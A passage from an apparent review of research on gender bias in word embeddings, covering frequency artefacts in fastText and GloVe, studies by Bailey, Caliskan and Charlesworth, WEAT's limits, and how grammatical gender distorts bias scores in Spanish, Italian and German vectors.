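In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, a follow-up to the 2022 experiments, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) added fastText and again used Wikipedia. They sorted words into frequency bands, drew 500 random pairs for every combination of bands, and averaged the cosine similarities. Pairs of frequent words had the highest average similarity in skip-gram, GloVe and fastText.

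In shuffled text, every combination should have the same average similarity, but words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still lay close together in all three methods. Four more shuffles gave the same result, and so did a measure based on distance instead of angle. The two directions of greatest variation in the vectors also closely tracked word frequency, and they did so even more clearly after shuffling.

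In their explanation, a frequent word in shuffled text has a broad random sample of the vocabulary as its neighbours. No particular neighbours dominate, so its vector is shaped mostly by its frequency, which it shares with other frequent words. A word with only 100 occurrences has a small, noisy set of neighbours, which pull its vector in an arbitrary direction. Frequent words therefore end up close together, while rare words are scattered.

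A made-up example shows how this can turn into a gender score. Suppose one component of each vector reflects frequency, with a value of 0.7 for "he", 0.6 for "she", 0.5 for a common word such as "new" and −0.3 for a rare word such as "lioness". The component then adds these amounts to the female-minus-male score:

new: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05

lioness: −0.3 × (0.6 − 0.7) = +0.03

In GloVe, common words shift toward male and rare words toward female, regardless of which gender the text associates them with.

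The female list includes the rare word "hers", which makes up an eighth of the female average, so a small artefact in its similarities could account for the whole male lean. Among fastText's top 1,000 words, the average d is only about −0.14, by the rough estimate given earlier. If a word's sixteen similarities have a standard deviation of 0.06, the male and female averages differ by 0.008. If "hers" were 0.07 less similar to common words than a more frequent female word would be, the female average would drop by 0.009, which is enough to produce that difference. Nobody has measured this effect in the published vectors.

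### Seventy-eight settings

This effect could depend on how a particular model was trained, so in the follow-up the researchers trained 78 models on shuffled text, 6 with GloVe, 36 with skip-gram and 36 with fastText. They varied the window size (2, 5 or 10 words) and whether each word's two vectors were added together. For skip-gram and fastText, they also varied the number of random words drawn for each real pair (1, 5 or 15) and how strongly those draws favored common words.

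For each version, they measured how far the average similarities in the frequency bands differed from the overall average, then compared the result with a control in which they had scrambled the similarities. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 versions, and no setting reliably made the dependence stronger or weaker with cosine similarity. But these runs measured similarity between words in general and did not produce gender scores.

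The published fastText vectors fall partly outside the tested range. Mikolov and colleagues used 10 random words per real one, which lies within it, but a window of 15 words, which doesn't. They also discarded many occurrences of common words, something the 78 versions did not vary. A word that makes up a fraction f of the text loses each occurrence with probability

1 − √(t / f), with t = 0.00001

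In a text of N words, the number of occurrences left is therefore

N · f · √(t / f) = N · √(t · f)

Training therefore uses common words in proportion to the square root of their frequency. In Wikipedia, "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she", and this step reduces the ratio to 1.8. That may weaken the artefact, but it leaves an imbalance in the same direction.

### Making "he" rare

To test how frequency affects gender scores in real text, the follow-up reduced the lists to one word each, "she" and "he". The researchers deleted randomly chosen sentences containing "he" until the word occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000, while "she" stayed at more than 3 million. Because the remaining sentences with "he" were a random sample, the researchers considered the mix of words around "he" unchanged. They then scored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, a collection of English words that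 people have rated as feminine or masculine.

In fastText, scores in every frequency band moved toward female as "he" became rarer. When "he" was rare enough, all the words leaned female. In skip-gram, only the scores of the most frequent words moved toward female.

The effect was strongest in GloVe, where frequent words moved toward whichever pronoun was more common and rare words moved toward the less common one. When "he" was rarest, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" could score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Words gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", shifted in the same way as stereotyped ones such as "beauty". Comparing "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor" showed similar shifts, so the effect is not specific to gender.

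*Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reports that changing how often "boy" occurs altered the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl", which researchers use to find the gender direction.

When the researchers deleted sentences with "she" instead, skip-gram and GloVe behaved as expected, but the fastText results did not mirror those of the first experiment. The researchers write that they have no hypothesis about why. A simple rule that words drift toward the more common pronoun therefore does not fully explain the fastText results.

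Deleting sentences changes the contexts in which words appear as well as their frequency. Each deleted sentence about a man in a battle removes a male context for "battle", while the sentences about women in battles remain. Some of the shift toward female may therefore reflect text that has become more about women. In addition, no run made "she" and "he" equally common. Even the mildest left "she" more than three times as common as "he", about the reverse of the original imbalance.

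Shuffled text avoids the first problem, but neither study reports gender scores for fastText vectors trained on it. The evidence for fastText comes from two separate findings. Frequency affects similarity even when no associations exist, and gender scores shift when "he" becomes rare. Together, these findings make a frequency artefact likely, but they don't establish how large it is in Facebook's vectors.

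### Were male words more common in fastText's training text?

All of these experiments used Wikipedia. fastText's main English vectors come from Common Crawl, where the imbalance between male and female words may be smaller. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) found that words for people in general lie closer to words for men than to words for women in the fastText vectors. They argue that frequency can't explain this because their male words were not significantly more common than their female ones.

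In their *Supplementary online materials*, Bailey and her co-authors ranked their 36 male and 38 female words by their order in the fastText file, with the most common first. The mean rank was 35.39 for the male words and 39.50 for the female words. A Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to rank ahead of the other, gave a p-value of 0.416.

This test could easily give a non-significant result despite the frequency imbalance under which the artefact appeared. It uses only the words' ranks, from 1 to 74 in the combined list, so "he" could be one place ahead of "she" whether it is 2% more common or three times as common. In the Wikipedia counts of the sixteen gender words, the male words are about three times as common in total, yet a Mann-Whitney test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.28 (original calculation).

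Bailey's lists seem better balanced than the sixteen words. Her test statistic implies that the male word is more common in 56% of all male–female pairs, compared with 67% for the sixteen words in Wikipedia.

Bailey and colleagues add that greater frequency would not matter much in any case. Vectors for rarer words are less accurate, but the extra noise would bring words for people closer to words for men only if it were directional. The shuffling experiments suggest that it can be, since frequent words lie systematically closer to one another than to rare ones.

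In a more persuasive check, reported in the supplement, Bailey and colleagues removed "he", "him", "his", "man" and similar words that can refer to people of any gender, along with their female counterparts and "hers". The removed pronouns have the widest frequency gaps in Wikipedia, yet the difference between male and female words fell only from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. Pronoun frequency is therefore unlikely to explain their finding. The counts over the whole vocabulary have no comparable check, and six of the sixteen words they are based on are pronouns.

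### Which claims about the vocabulary hold up

The counts still describe the vectors correctly. If 65% of fastText's 1,000 most frequent words lie closer to the male list, software that uses those vectors works with that lean, whatever its cause. But the experiments weaken the inference from the vectors to the text they were trained on, and so to a masculine default in the way people write.

The decline in the male share from common to rare words is the weakest evidence for a male default, because shuffled text produces a similar trend. There is also less reason to think that women's representation improved between the GloVe and fastText releases, because GloVe was the method most sensitive to frequency in the sentence-dropping experiment.

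This does not prove that the male majority is entirely an artefact. Valentini and colleagues attribute the dependence on frequency to the measure rather than the text, but shuffling the text leaves frequency as the only pattern a vector could record. The artefact may be weaker in real text, where words have meaningful neighbours.

Wikipedia also has a male default in a simpler sense, because "he" is far more common there than "she". Valentini and colleagues call this disparity a type of bias in itself, which researchers can measure by counting words. Part of it may come from the use of "he" for a person of unknown gender, as Bailey and colleagues point out about "he" in books and news.

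Comparisons between words of similar frequency are on firmer ground. If frequency adds the same amount c to the scores of two words x and y, it cancels when one subtracts them:

[s(x) + c] − [s(y) + c] = s(x) − s(y)

A finding that one occupation leans more female than another equally common one can therefore hold even if the zero point is off. The same is true of a WEAT result when the two sets of target words are about equally frequent. The share of male-leaning words, however, depends on exactly where zero lies.

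### A test on the published vectors

FastText's file lists words in order of frequency, so comparing the ranks of the sixteen gender words is a direct test of whether frequency creates the apparent male lean. Word frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so a word at rank 20 is about three times as common as one at rank 60. If the male and female words are close in rank, frequency can explain little of the lean.

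If the male and female words have very different average frequencies, the count needs new lists. The follow-up recommends choosing words so that the two averages are similar. Pronouns are hard to match because the frequency of "she" in Wikipedia falls in the wide gap between those of "his" and "him". Other words match well in frequency, such as "girl" with "boy" and "daughter" with "brother", although the second pair differs in meaning. Bailey's 74 words would give a larger pool to choose from.

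The researcher would then repeat the count with matched lists, and again with lists whose female words are more common. If the male share of the top 1,000 stayed near 65% both times, that would be good evidence of a real lean. If it fell to about half with matched lists and below half with reversed ones, frequency would be the better explanation. Running the same count with pairs of gender-neutral words at the original sixteen ranks would show how large a majority can arise from frequency alone.

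Training the same fastText model on shuffled Common Crawl text would be the missing experiment. It would take more work but is feasible, since Mikolov and colleagues report that training took three days on a single multi-core machine. If most words in those vectors leaned male, that would show that fastText's method can create a male majority from word frequency alone. The matched lists would still be needed to tell how much of the 65% arose that way.

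## Which words and ideas lean male or female, and whether this matches the world

Word frequency can move the point at which a vocabulary counts as neutral, but it doesn't explain why one of two equally common words leans further toward women. To find out what the gendered words are about, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a clear female lean and the 1,000 most frequent with a clear male lean (a d of at least 0.5 and p below 0.05). They used an algorithm to sort each list into eleven clusters of words with similar vectors, then named the clusters. They report no clusters for fastText.

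The female clusters cover beauty, fashion, cooking, luxury, health and relationships, celebrities and modelling, women's names, advertising words and titles of web articles. Two more consist of sexual words. The male clusters include two about engineering and two about sport, as well as big tech, religion, war and violence, adventure and music, and men's names. The remaining two male clusters contain non-English words and numbers. "CEO" and "Chairman" are in the cluster of men's names.

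Some of these clusters reflect web pages more than they reflect women and men. "CLICK", "FREE" and "WOW" are typical of online advertising. In nearly every cluster, the words are either almost all capitalised or almost all lower-case. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between headings and body text.

The sexual clusters also contain ordinary words such as "girl", "Mom", "teens" and "Asian", presumably because pornographic pages use them often. "Girl" is one of the eight words that define the female side of SC-WEAT, so a word can score as female partly because it resembles the vocabulary of pornography. Repeating the analysis without "girl" would show how much this affects the scores.

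Caliskan and colleagues also examined technology words in both embeddings. They started from twelve company names, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, found the 10,000 words closest to them in each embedding, and kept the 965 that appeared in both lists. Of these, 62% lean male, slightly above the share for the top 100,000 words (57% in fastText and 55% in GloVe). The difference is clearer when only strong associations count. In fastText, 19% of the technology words have a large male association and 9% a large female one, compared with 15% and 12% of the top 100,000.

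### Nouns, verbs and adjectives

According to the paper's abstract, the top male words are typically verbs and the top female words typically adjectives and adverbs. The counts don't support this description. They cover the 10,000 most frequent words associated with each gender:

| Part of speech | fastText: female | fastText: male | GloVe: female | GloVe: male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 8,581 | 8,109 | 7,819 | 7,844 |
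| Verbs | 482 | 613 | 769 | 594 |
| Adjectives | 570 | 524 | 857 | 495 |
| Adverbs | 55 | 69 | 133 | 45 |
| Other | 312 | 685 | 422 | 1,022 |

About four in five of the words that lean male or female are nouns in each embedding. In fastText, verbs make up 6% of the male words and a smaller share of the female words, while in GloVe the female words include more verbs than the male words.

GloVe has many more adjectives and adverbs among the female words than among the male words, but fastText has only 46 more adjectives and 14 fewer adverbs. If each word is treated as an independent draw, the fastText differences could easily be due to chance (original calculation).

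Caliskan and colleagues link the verbs to a stereotype of men as active, and the adjectives to the idea that writers describe women more because they treat men as the default. Each idea has support from only one of the two embeddings. The researchers also suggest that language presents men as individuals, because 352 of the top 1,000 male words in GloVe are singular proper nouns, compared with 275 of the top 1,000 female words. In fastText, the female words include more singular proper nouns than the male words, 331 compared with 298.

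Part-of-speech tagging adds uncertainty because taggers normally rely on the rest of the sentence, which a list of single words lacks. For example, "fight", one of the abstract's examples of a male verb, is also a noun.

### Pleasant words and powerful words

Caliskan and colleagues compared gender association with human ratings of almost 20,000 English words. The ratings cover pleasantness, arousal (how active or passive a word feels) and dominance (how far it suggests control or submission). In the table, a positive correlation means that words with higher ratings lean female:

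| Rating | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's text gives 0.09 for pleasantness and −0.19 for dominance without identifying the embedding. Both values are close to the GloVe figures, and neither matches the fastText figures.

All these correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which in fastText is 2% for pleasantness and 0.5% for dominance. The p-values are tiny because the sample is large. Among words with a d beyond 0.8, the fastText correlation rises to 0.22 for pleasantness but reaches only −0.09 for dominance. The ratings therefore reflect a slight tilt across the vocabulary and barely help predict which way any particular word leans.

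Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, also found that pleasant words lean female, in a wider set of seven models (one word2vec, four GloVe and two fastText). Rozado projected 3,623 words that researchers had labelled positive or negative onto several gender directions. In most models, the positive words leaned female and the negative ones male. GloVe vectors trained on Twitter showed no overall lean, and a gender direction made from first names gave nearly neutral results in five of the seven models. Sixteen other word lists, taken together, also showed a mild female lean for positive words.

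Rozado also reviewed the abstracts and introductions of 28 papers on bias in word embeddings. Of the 26 that mentioned gender, 19 described bias against women and none considered bias against men. In a 2019 preprint of the study, Rozado pointed out that "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" lie closer to male words, as "engineer" does, and concluded that concern about bias against women is perhaps overstated.

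A researcher who tests only prestigious occupations will miss the unflattering words that lean male. But a favourable average for women doesn't cancel a specific disadvantage. A program that ranks candidates for an engineering job depends on whether "engineer" leans male or female, so a female candidate doesn't benefit from "lovely" leaning female. Pleasantness can also be part of a stereotype, since the female words in GloVe are on average slightly more pleasant and less dominant.

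### Words for people

English has many words that should apply equally to everyone, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity". Bailey and colleagues compared 30 of them with their lists of male and female words in the fastText Common Crawl vectors. They then did the same with words for what people are like and what people do. Male words were closer every time:

| Words compared | Number | Difference in cosine similarity | Difference in standard deviations |
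|---|---|---|---|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.017 | 0.465 |
| Traits, such as "extroverted" | 538 | 0.013 | 0.286 |
| Traits from research on stereotypes | 178 | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| Verbs, such as "love" and "annoy" | 252 | 0.011 | 0.264 |

The result also held in GloVe and did not depend on any single word. It also held without "he", "man" and other male words that can refer to a person of any gender, so it is the best evidence that men are the default in the fastText vectors. The effect is moderate for the words for people and small for traits and verbs.

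A second fastText study found the reverse for traits. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained their own vectors on seven collections of speech, books, films and television for children and adults, totaling about 65 million words. They scored 170 traits, averaging each with five synonyms, and 76% leaned female.

The studies differ in their texts, traits and gender words, so both results may be correct. Charlesworth and colleagues used family words such as "mommy" and "grandpa", which suit conversations with small children better than the web. More troubling, both teams explain their opposite results by a male default, the theory that people in general are thought of as men. Bailey and colleagues predicted from this that traits would lie closer to men, while Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that traits lie closer to women because speakers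 describe whoever is not the default. If the theory can explain a lean in either direction, neither direction is evidence for it. Words for people are a better test because the theory makes a clear prediction about them.

### Whether only women are stereotyped

Bailey and colleagues also compared female and male words with 145 traits that three raters agreed were typical of women or of men. Female words were closer to the traits typical of women, while male words were about equally close to both kinds. They call this an asymmetry, in which the vectors associate men with the whole range of human traits and women with a narrower set.

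WEAT cannot detect such a pattern because it subtracts twice. Suppose male words have a similarity of 0.20 to both kinds of trait, and female words have 0.20 to female traits and 0.18 to male ones. The difference between the two subtractions is

(0.20 − 0.18) − (0.20 − 0.20) = 0.02

Now suppose the stereotypes are symmetrical, with a similarity of 0.20 between each gender and its own traits and 0.19 between each gender and the other's:

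(0.20 − 0.19) − (0.19 − 0.20) = 0.02

The numerator of WEAT is the same in both cases, although only the first is asymmetrical.

The asymmetry is less certain than the paper suggests, because the evidence that only women are stereotyped is weak. The male words were 0.003 closer to male traits than to female ones, which is not significant. The female words were 0.016 closer to female traits, with a p-value just under 0.05. Each figure has a standard error of 0.007. If stereotypes of the same total size were symmetrical, both figures would be about 0.0095, which is within one standard error of each. The 178 traits from earlier research give the same result. Both trait studies do establish that stereotyping exists, since the combined difference is significant in each.

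Verbs show a clearer but different asymmetry. Bailey and colleagues labeled verbs as female (such as "giggle") or male (such as "kill") using earlier research on which verbs go with women or men on Wikipedia. Female words were 0.022 closer to the female verbs than to the male verbs. Male words were also closer to the female verbs, by 0.008, but this difference was not significant. Part of the asymmetry may come from the verbs' subject matter, if verbs like "kiss" and "gossip" belong to writing about private life, where words such as "girl" and "boy" are also common.

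### Why biomedical vectors give two answers

Bailey and colleagues repeated their analysis with vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, and found virtually the same closeness between people and men. Yet Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, report that biomedical vectors had the least gender bias of the four domains they tested. They ran five WEAT comparisons on word2vec vectors trained on articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature. One version used a window of 2 words and the other a window of 30. Positive effect sizes below follow the stereotype, with the first topic leaning male relative to the second:

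| Comparison | Google News | PubMed, window 2 | PubMed, window 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.37 | −0.42 | 0.67 |
| Maths and arts | 1.02 | −1.40 | −1.20 |
| Science and arts | 1.25 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Strength and weakness | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

All five Google News results are significant, but only one PubMed result is, for strength and weakness with the wider window.

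The two findings are compatible because they come from different measures. A male lean that affects all topics equally cancels out in WEAT but still shows up in Bailey's comparison. For example, if career words, family words and words for people are all 0.02 closer to men, the WEAT score is zero, but the words for people still lean male. The texts also differ, since only Bailey and colleagues mention clinical notes.

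"Least bias" also understates the bias in the PubMed results. Chaloner and Maldonado used a one-sided test, which looks only for bias in the expected direction. For maths versus arts, the effect size is −1.40 and the p-value is 0.9996, so a test in the other direction would find a strong association between the arts and men. This may be because the arts list includes "novel" and "literature", which in a medical article usually mean "new" and "published research".

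Their only fastText vectors came from GAP, a small set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Career words still leaned male relative to family words, with an effect size of 1.44, so balancing pronouns did not remove this stereotype. GAP is too small to represent fastText in general. Its vocabulary had just 7,400 words and lacked 39 of the 50 words for intelligence and appearance.

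### Comparison with human stereotypes

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared GloVe with published results from the Implicit Association Test, the psychological test on which WEAT is based, and found the same direction of association in every case they tried. When male and female terms were tested against maths and arts, the effect size was 0.82 in people and 1.06 in GloVe. For science and arts, it was 1.47 in people and 1.24 in GloVe. These sizes are on different scales, so the main finding is that the directions agree.

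Charlesworth and colleagues ran similar tests on fastText vectors from their seven collections. On average, women were associated with home, reading, the arts and "good" words, and men with work, maths, science and "bad" words, with an overall effect size of 0.57. The effect size was 0.61 even in the speech of children with an average age of about three. It was smallest in films and television, at 0.27 for children's and 0.32 for adults', and neither result was significant.

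The averages are more reliable than the individual results. Fewer than ten of the 28 results were significant, and four pointed the other way. Parents' speech to children, for instance, showed no association between women and home. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that parents at home may say "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon" about equally often.

They also compared their trait scores with older surveys in which people had judged traits as masculine or feminine. The scores correlated at 0.50 with children's ratings of 20 traits and at 0.72 with adults' ratings of 23. These samples are small, but the agreement supports the claim that the scores capture stereotypes people hold. It can't show whether the stereotypes are true, because the surveys record beliefs about women and men, not their behavior.

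### Comparison with the labour market

Occupations do have an outside standard, since governments count how many women work in each. Researchers have compared several embeddings with these figures:

- **United States, 2015:** Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupations in GloVe and the share of their workers who are women.
- **United Kingdom:** *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations.
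- **United States, 1998:** Charlesworth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 for 82 occupations in their fastText vectors.

The lower figures don't show that British English or fastText is less accurate, because the studies used different occupations and texts. All of them also needed single-word job titles. Charlesworth and colleagues had far less text, most of it from books published before 1923, and compared it with a labour market some 75 years later. Some of their results were odd, such as a female lean for "sheriff" in children's speech. Rare words in small collections have unreliable vectors, which lowers any correlation.

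In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared the gender associations of occupations in text, including historical text, with women's share of the jobs. The two matched across occupations in 2015, and the average association followed women's average share over the decades. The 2015 match is stronger evidence, because two averages that both rise over a century will correlate even if they are unrelated.

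The gender leanings of first names also match population statistics. For names that both women and men use, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a correlation of 0.84 between the GloVe scores and the share of women among people with the name in the 1990 US census. Few people would call it prejudice that a name leans female when most people who have it are women. The result shows that vectors trained only on text can reflect a fact about the population.

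### Comparison between places

If word vectors reflect the society that produced the text, they should differ between places with wider and narrower gender gaps. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, using English-language tweets from 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). The study is older than its posting date suggests, since the tweets are from 2018 and it cites no later work.

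Researchers trained separate vectors for each place and measured how far sets of words, such as those for government or childcare, leaned male or female. In countries where government words leaned more female, women had more political power. The word scores accounted for 28% of the variation in an index of political empowerment. None of the four sets of random words accounted for more than 9% of the variation in any gender gap.

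For three of the US results, they also compared embedding methods. The figures are the share of variation between regions that the word scores account for:

| Word set and statistic | word2vec skip-gram | word2vec CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat words and the pay gap | 61% | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Crime words and women in state legislatures | 49% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Science and technology words and women's share of maths and computing degrees | 30% | 28% | 30% | 26% |

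The relationship appears with all four methods. It is weaker with fastText than with skip-gram word2vec in every row, so fastText may be less sensitive for small collections of tweets.

All these percentages are probably too high, because for this comparison Friedman and colleagues selected the words in each set that best fitted the statistics, then measured the fit on the same regions. The three pairs were also among the strongest of 45 combinations of word set and statistic. It makes sense that science words follow science degrees, but the link between threat words and pay is harder to explain. Where words like "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female, women earned less relative to men. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but the correlation does not test this.

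### Accurate description or stereotype

*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), a review for social psychologists, concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. The occupational studies support this for the ranking of occupations, since jobs with more women generally have vectors that lean more female.

A correlation cannot show whether the vectors exaggerate gender differences between occupations. If women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of workers in three occupations, and the occupations score −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the scores were −0.9, 0 and 0.9, which are three times as far apart, or if 0.5 were subtracted from every score, which would make all three occupations lean male. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore compatible with vectors that match the labour market, exaggerate its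 gender differences, or lean male overall.

Researchers disagree about what to call associations that match real-world statistics. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan call them "veridical", meaning true to the facts, and reserve "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. Rozado objects that much of the literature uses "bias" for both kinds, and proposes separate terms for models that capture real differences between groups and models that discriminate.

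The distinction between fact and stereotype is useful, but a single vector can reflect both. Some sentences about nurses describe real nurses, most of whom are women. In others, a writer calls an imaginary nurse "she" out of habit. Training combines the two, and the finished vector doesn't separate them. Facts and stereotypes can also influence each other. Charlesworth and colleagues note that beliefs about which jobs suit women can influence who takes them, and that people then form their beliefs from what they see.

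An accurate association can also lead to an unfair decision. If one engineer in ten is a woman, a male lean for "engineer" reflects the profession correctly, but it is no evidence of how good an engineer a particular woman is. A program that lowers her score because of the lean penalizes her for the makeup of her profession, even though her CV already lists her own qualifications.

Measuring whether text exaggerates the gender split in an occupation would require putting the text and the labour market on the same scale. For example, researchers could compare how often writers refer to nurses as "she", as a percentage, with the percentage of nurses who are women. Counting references to real people separately from references to imaginary or generic ones would also show how much of the association describes actual nurses and how much comes from writers' habits. Like the PMI measure, this count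 requires the original text.

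## Gender association in languages other than English

fastText matters more in other languages than in English, which has several large sets of word vectors to choose from. Languages such as Yoruba and Maithili have far fewer. The newer fastText release covers 157 languages, including Amharic, Somali, Swahili and Assamese. An older release, *Wiki word vectors*, covers 294 languages but was trained only on Wikipedia. The main studies of bias in fastText for languages other than English also used vectors trained on Wikipedia, so their results may not hold for the newer release.

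The usual bias tests were designed for English, where nouns for things have no grammatical gender. In many other languages these nouns are gendered, so an English-style test can produce a high bias score from grammar alone.

### How grammar can look like a stereotype

Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, and its articles and adjectives have to match. German also has a neuter. The gender of nouns for things is mostly arbitrary. For example, the sun is masculine in Spanish ("el sol") and feminine in German ("die Sonne"), and the moon is the reverse.

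Grammatical gender agreement changes which words a noun appears with. In Italian, "viaggio" (journey) is masculine and appears with "lungo" (long), while "gita" (trip) is feminine and appears with "lunga". Embedding algorithms learn a word's vector from the words around it, so nouns of the same gender end up closer together. Most words for women are also feminine, which brings them closer to feminine words for objects.

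Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, projected Italian word vectors onto the difference between the vectors of the words for "he" and "she". The grammatically feminine word "zuppa" (soup) leaned female by 0.079, almost as much as "nurse" did in English vectors (0.10).

To measure the effect more widely, they took 529 pairs of nouns for things, with translations, and trained word2vec vectors on the Italian, German and English Wikipedias. They compared the average cosine similarity of pairs that share a gender with that of pairs that don't, then did the same for the English translations of those pairs:

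| Pairs of nouns | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| The Italian pairs in English | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| The German pairs in English | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

Nouns that share a gender may also be more alike in meaning, and the English rows show how much of the gap comes from this. More than half of the German gap also appears in English. Subtracting the English gap leaves 0.048 for Italian and 0.033 for German.

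Gonen and colleagues then retrained the vectors after removing gender from the surrounding words. They changed these words to their feminine forms in Italian and to their dictionary forms in German. This removed 92% of the excess gap in Italian and all of it in German, which is strong evidence that agreement causes the excess. A simpler version that changed Italian words to the masculine removed only 35%, partly because the software did not link some common feminine forms, such as "delle" (of the), to their masculine counterparts.

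fastText may add a second cause, because it also uses spelling. In the Wikipedia release, "hora" (hour, feminine) shares the pieces ora, ra> and ora> with "señora" (lady). Word2vec has no such pieces, so the experiment by Gonen and colleagues does not show how much they contribute.

Grammatical gender can have a larger effect on word associations than the stereotype a researcher is looking for. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word2vec vectors on film and television subtitles in four languages. They ran WEAT on career and family words, then on masculine and feminine nouns. The association between grammatical gender and words for men and women had an effect size of 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum of 2. The career–family effect was 1.6 in English, but it was not significant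 in German, where it was 0.85, or in Spanish. It disappeared in both languages when they used only masculine nouns. Each language had fewer than three million words of text, so the lack of a significant career–family effect is weaker evidence than the large grammatical effect.

### Measuring gender after removing grammar

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, developed a way to separate grammatical gender from semantic gender in fastText vectors trained on the Spanish Wikipedia. They first computed an ordinary gender direction, d_PCA, from pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English.

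They then computed a grammatical direction, d_g, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups, because most of these nouns have no partner of the other gender to subtract. On nouns left out of the computation, d_g predicted gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

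The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlap but are far from identical. The last step subtracts the overlap:

d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g

If both directions have length one, their inner product is 0.389, and the subtraction removes 15% (0.389²) of the gender direction's squared length. Zhou and colleagues call the remainder, d_s, semantic gender. It is perpendicular to the grammatical direction.

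Most of the plotted nouns for things, such as "map" and "spoon", lie near zero on this direction, but job titles do not. The masculine form of a job title lies on the male side and the feminine form on the female side, as their meanings require, but the feminine form is farther from zero. On the grammatical direction, the two forms are about equally far from zero.

To put a number on this imbalance, Zhou and colleagues adapted WEAT. Each form of a job receives the usual association score s. The bias for that job is the difference between the sizes of the two scores:

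b = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

They also added up the scores of all the masculine forms and of all the feminine forms. The two totals differed by 3.69 in Spanish and 2.34 in French, and both differences were highly significant. The larger difference in Spanish doesn't mean that Spanish is more biased, because the Spanish list had 58 occupations and the French one had 23. If the totals cover only these occupations, the average gap per occupation is 0.06 in Spanish and 0.10 in French (original calculation).

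These figures use plain lists of male and female words, without the grammatical correction. They can still be used to compare a word's masculine and feminine forms if grammar shifts each form equally toward its own gender. For example, if the masculine form would score 0.02 toward male and the feminine form 0.06 toward female based on meaning alone, and grammar adds 0.05 to each, the scores become 0.07 and 0.11, but the difference is still 0.04. The plotted words suggest that grammar affects both forms about equally.

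The imbalance probably has more to do with how people use the masculine form than with stereotypes about particular jobs. Spanish speakers also use "abogado" (male lawyer) for a lawyer of unknown gender and "abogados" for a mixed group, which would move the masculine form's vector closer to gender-neutral. Feminine job titles are also rarer in most text, and word frequency affects fastText similarities.

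The same imbalance appears when researchers align Spanish and English vectors in one space, as some translation tools do. "Lawyer" lies closer to the masculine "abogado" than to the feminine "abogada", while "nurse" lies closer to "enfermera" than to "enfermero". Zhou and colleagues tested this with analogies such as "good is to doctor as *buena* is to …", where the feminine adjective calls for "doctora". They scored each answer as 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so a perfect average is 1. In Spanish, masculine forms averaged 0.69 and feminine forms 0.21, and the French results were similar. The test shows a masculine default but not its cause, since a program that always preferred the more common form would produce the same pattern.

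The gender associations of individual jobs also differ between languages. Occupations' gender scores in Spanish and English had a rank correlation of 0.45. "Nurse" and "mathematician" each had the same gender association in both languages, but "chef" did not.

The method assumes that nouns for things carry grammatical gender but no gender stereotypes. Xiao and Li (2026) question this assumption in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*. Spanish writers often link the moon, which is feminine, with softness and the sun, which is masculine, with strength. A grammatical direction learned from such nouns may include some of these stereotypes, so subtracting it could remove part of the bias that researchers want to measure.

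Xiao and Li worked with newer models, in which a noun's vector depends on the sentence around it, so they could reduce the problem by placing nouns in neutral sentences, which isn't possible with static vectors. But they also found that subtracting the average vector of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns gave a better direction for grammatical gender than discriminant analysis did, and that method can be tried with fastText.

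### Why translated word lists fail

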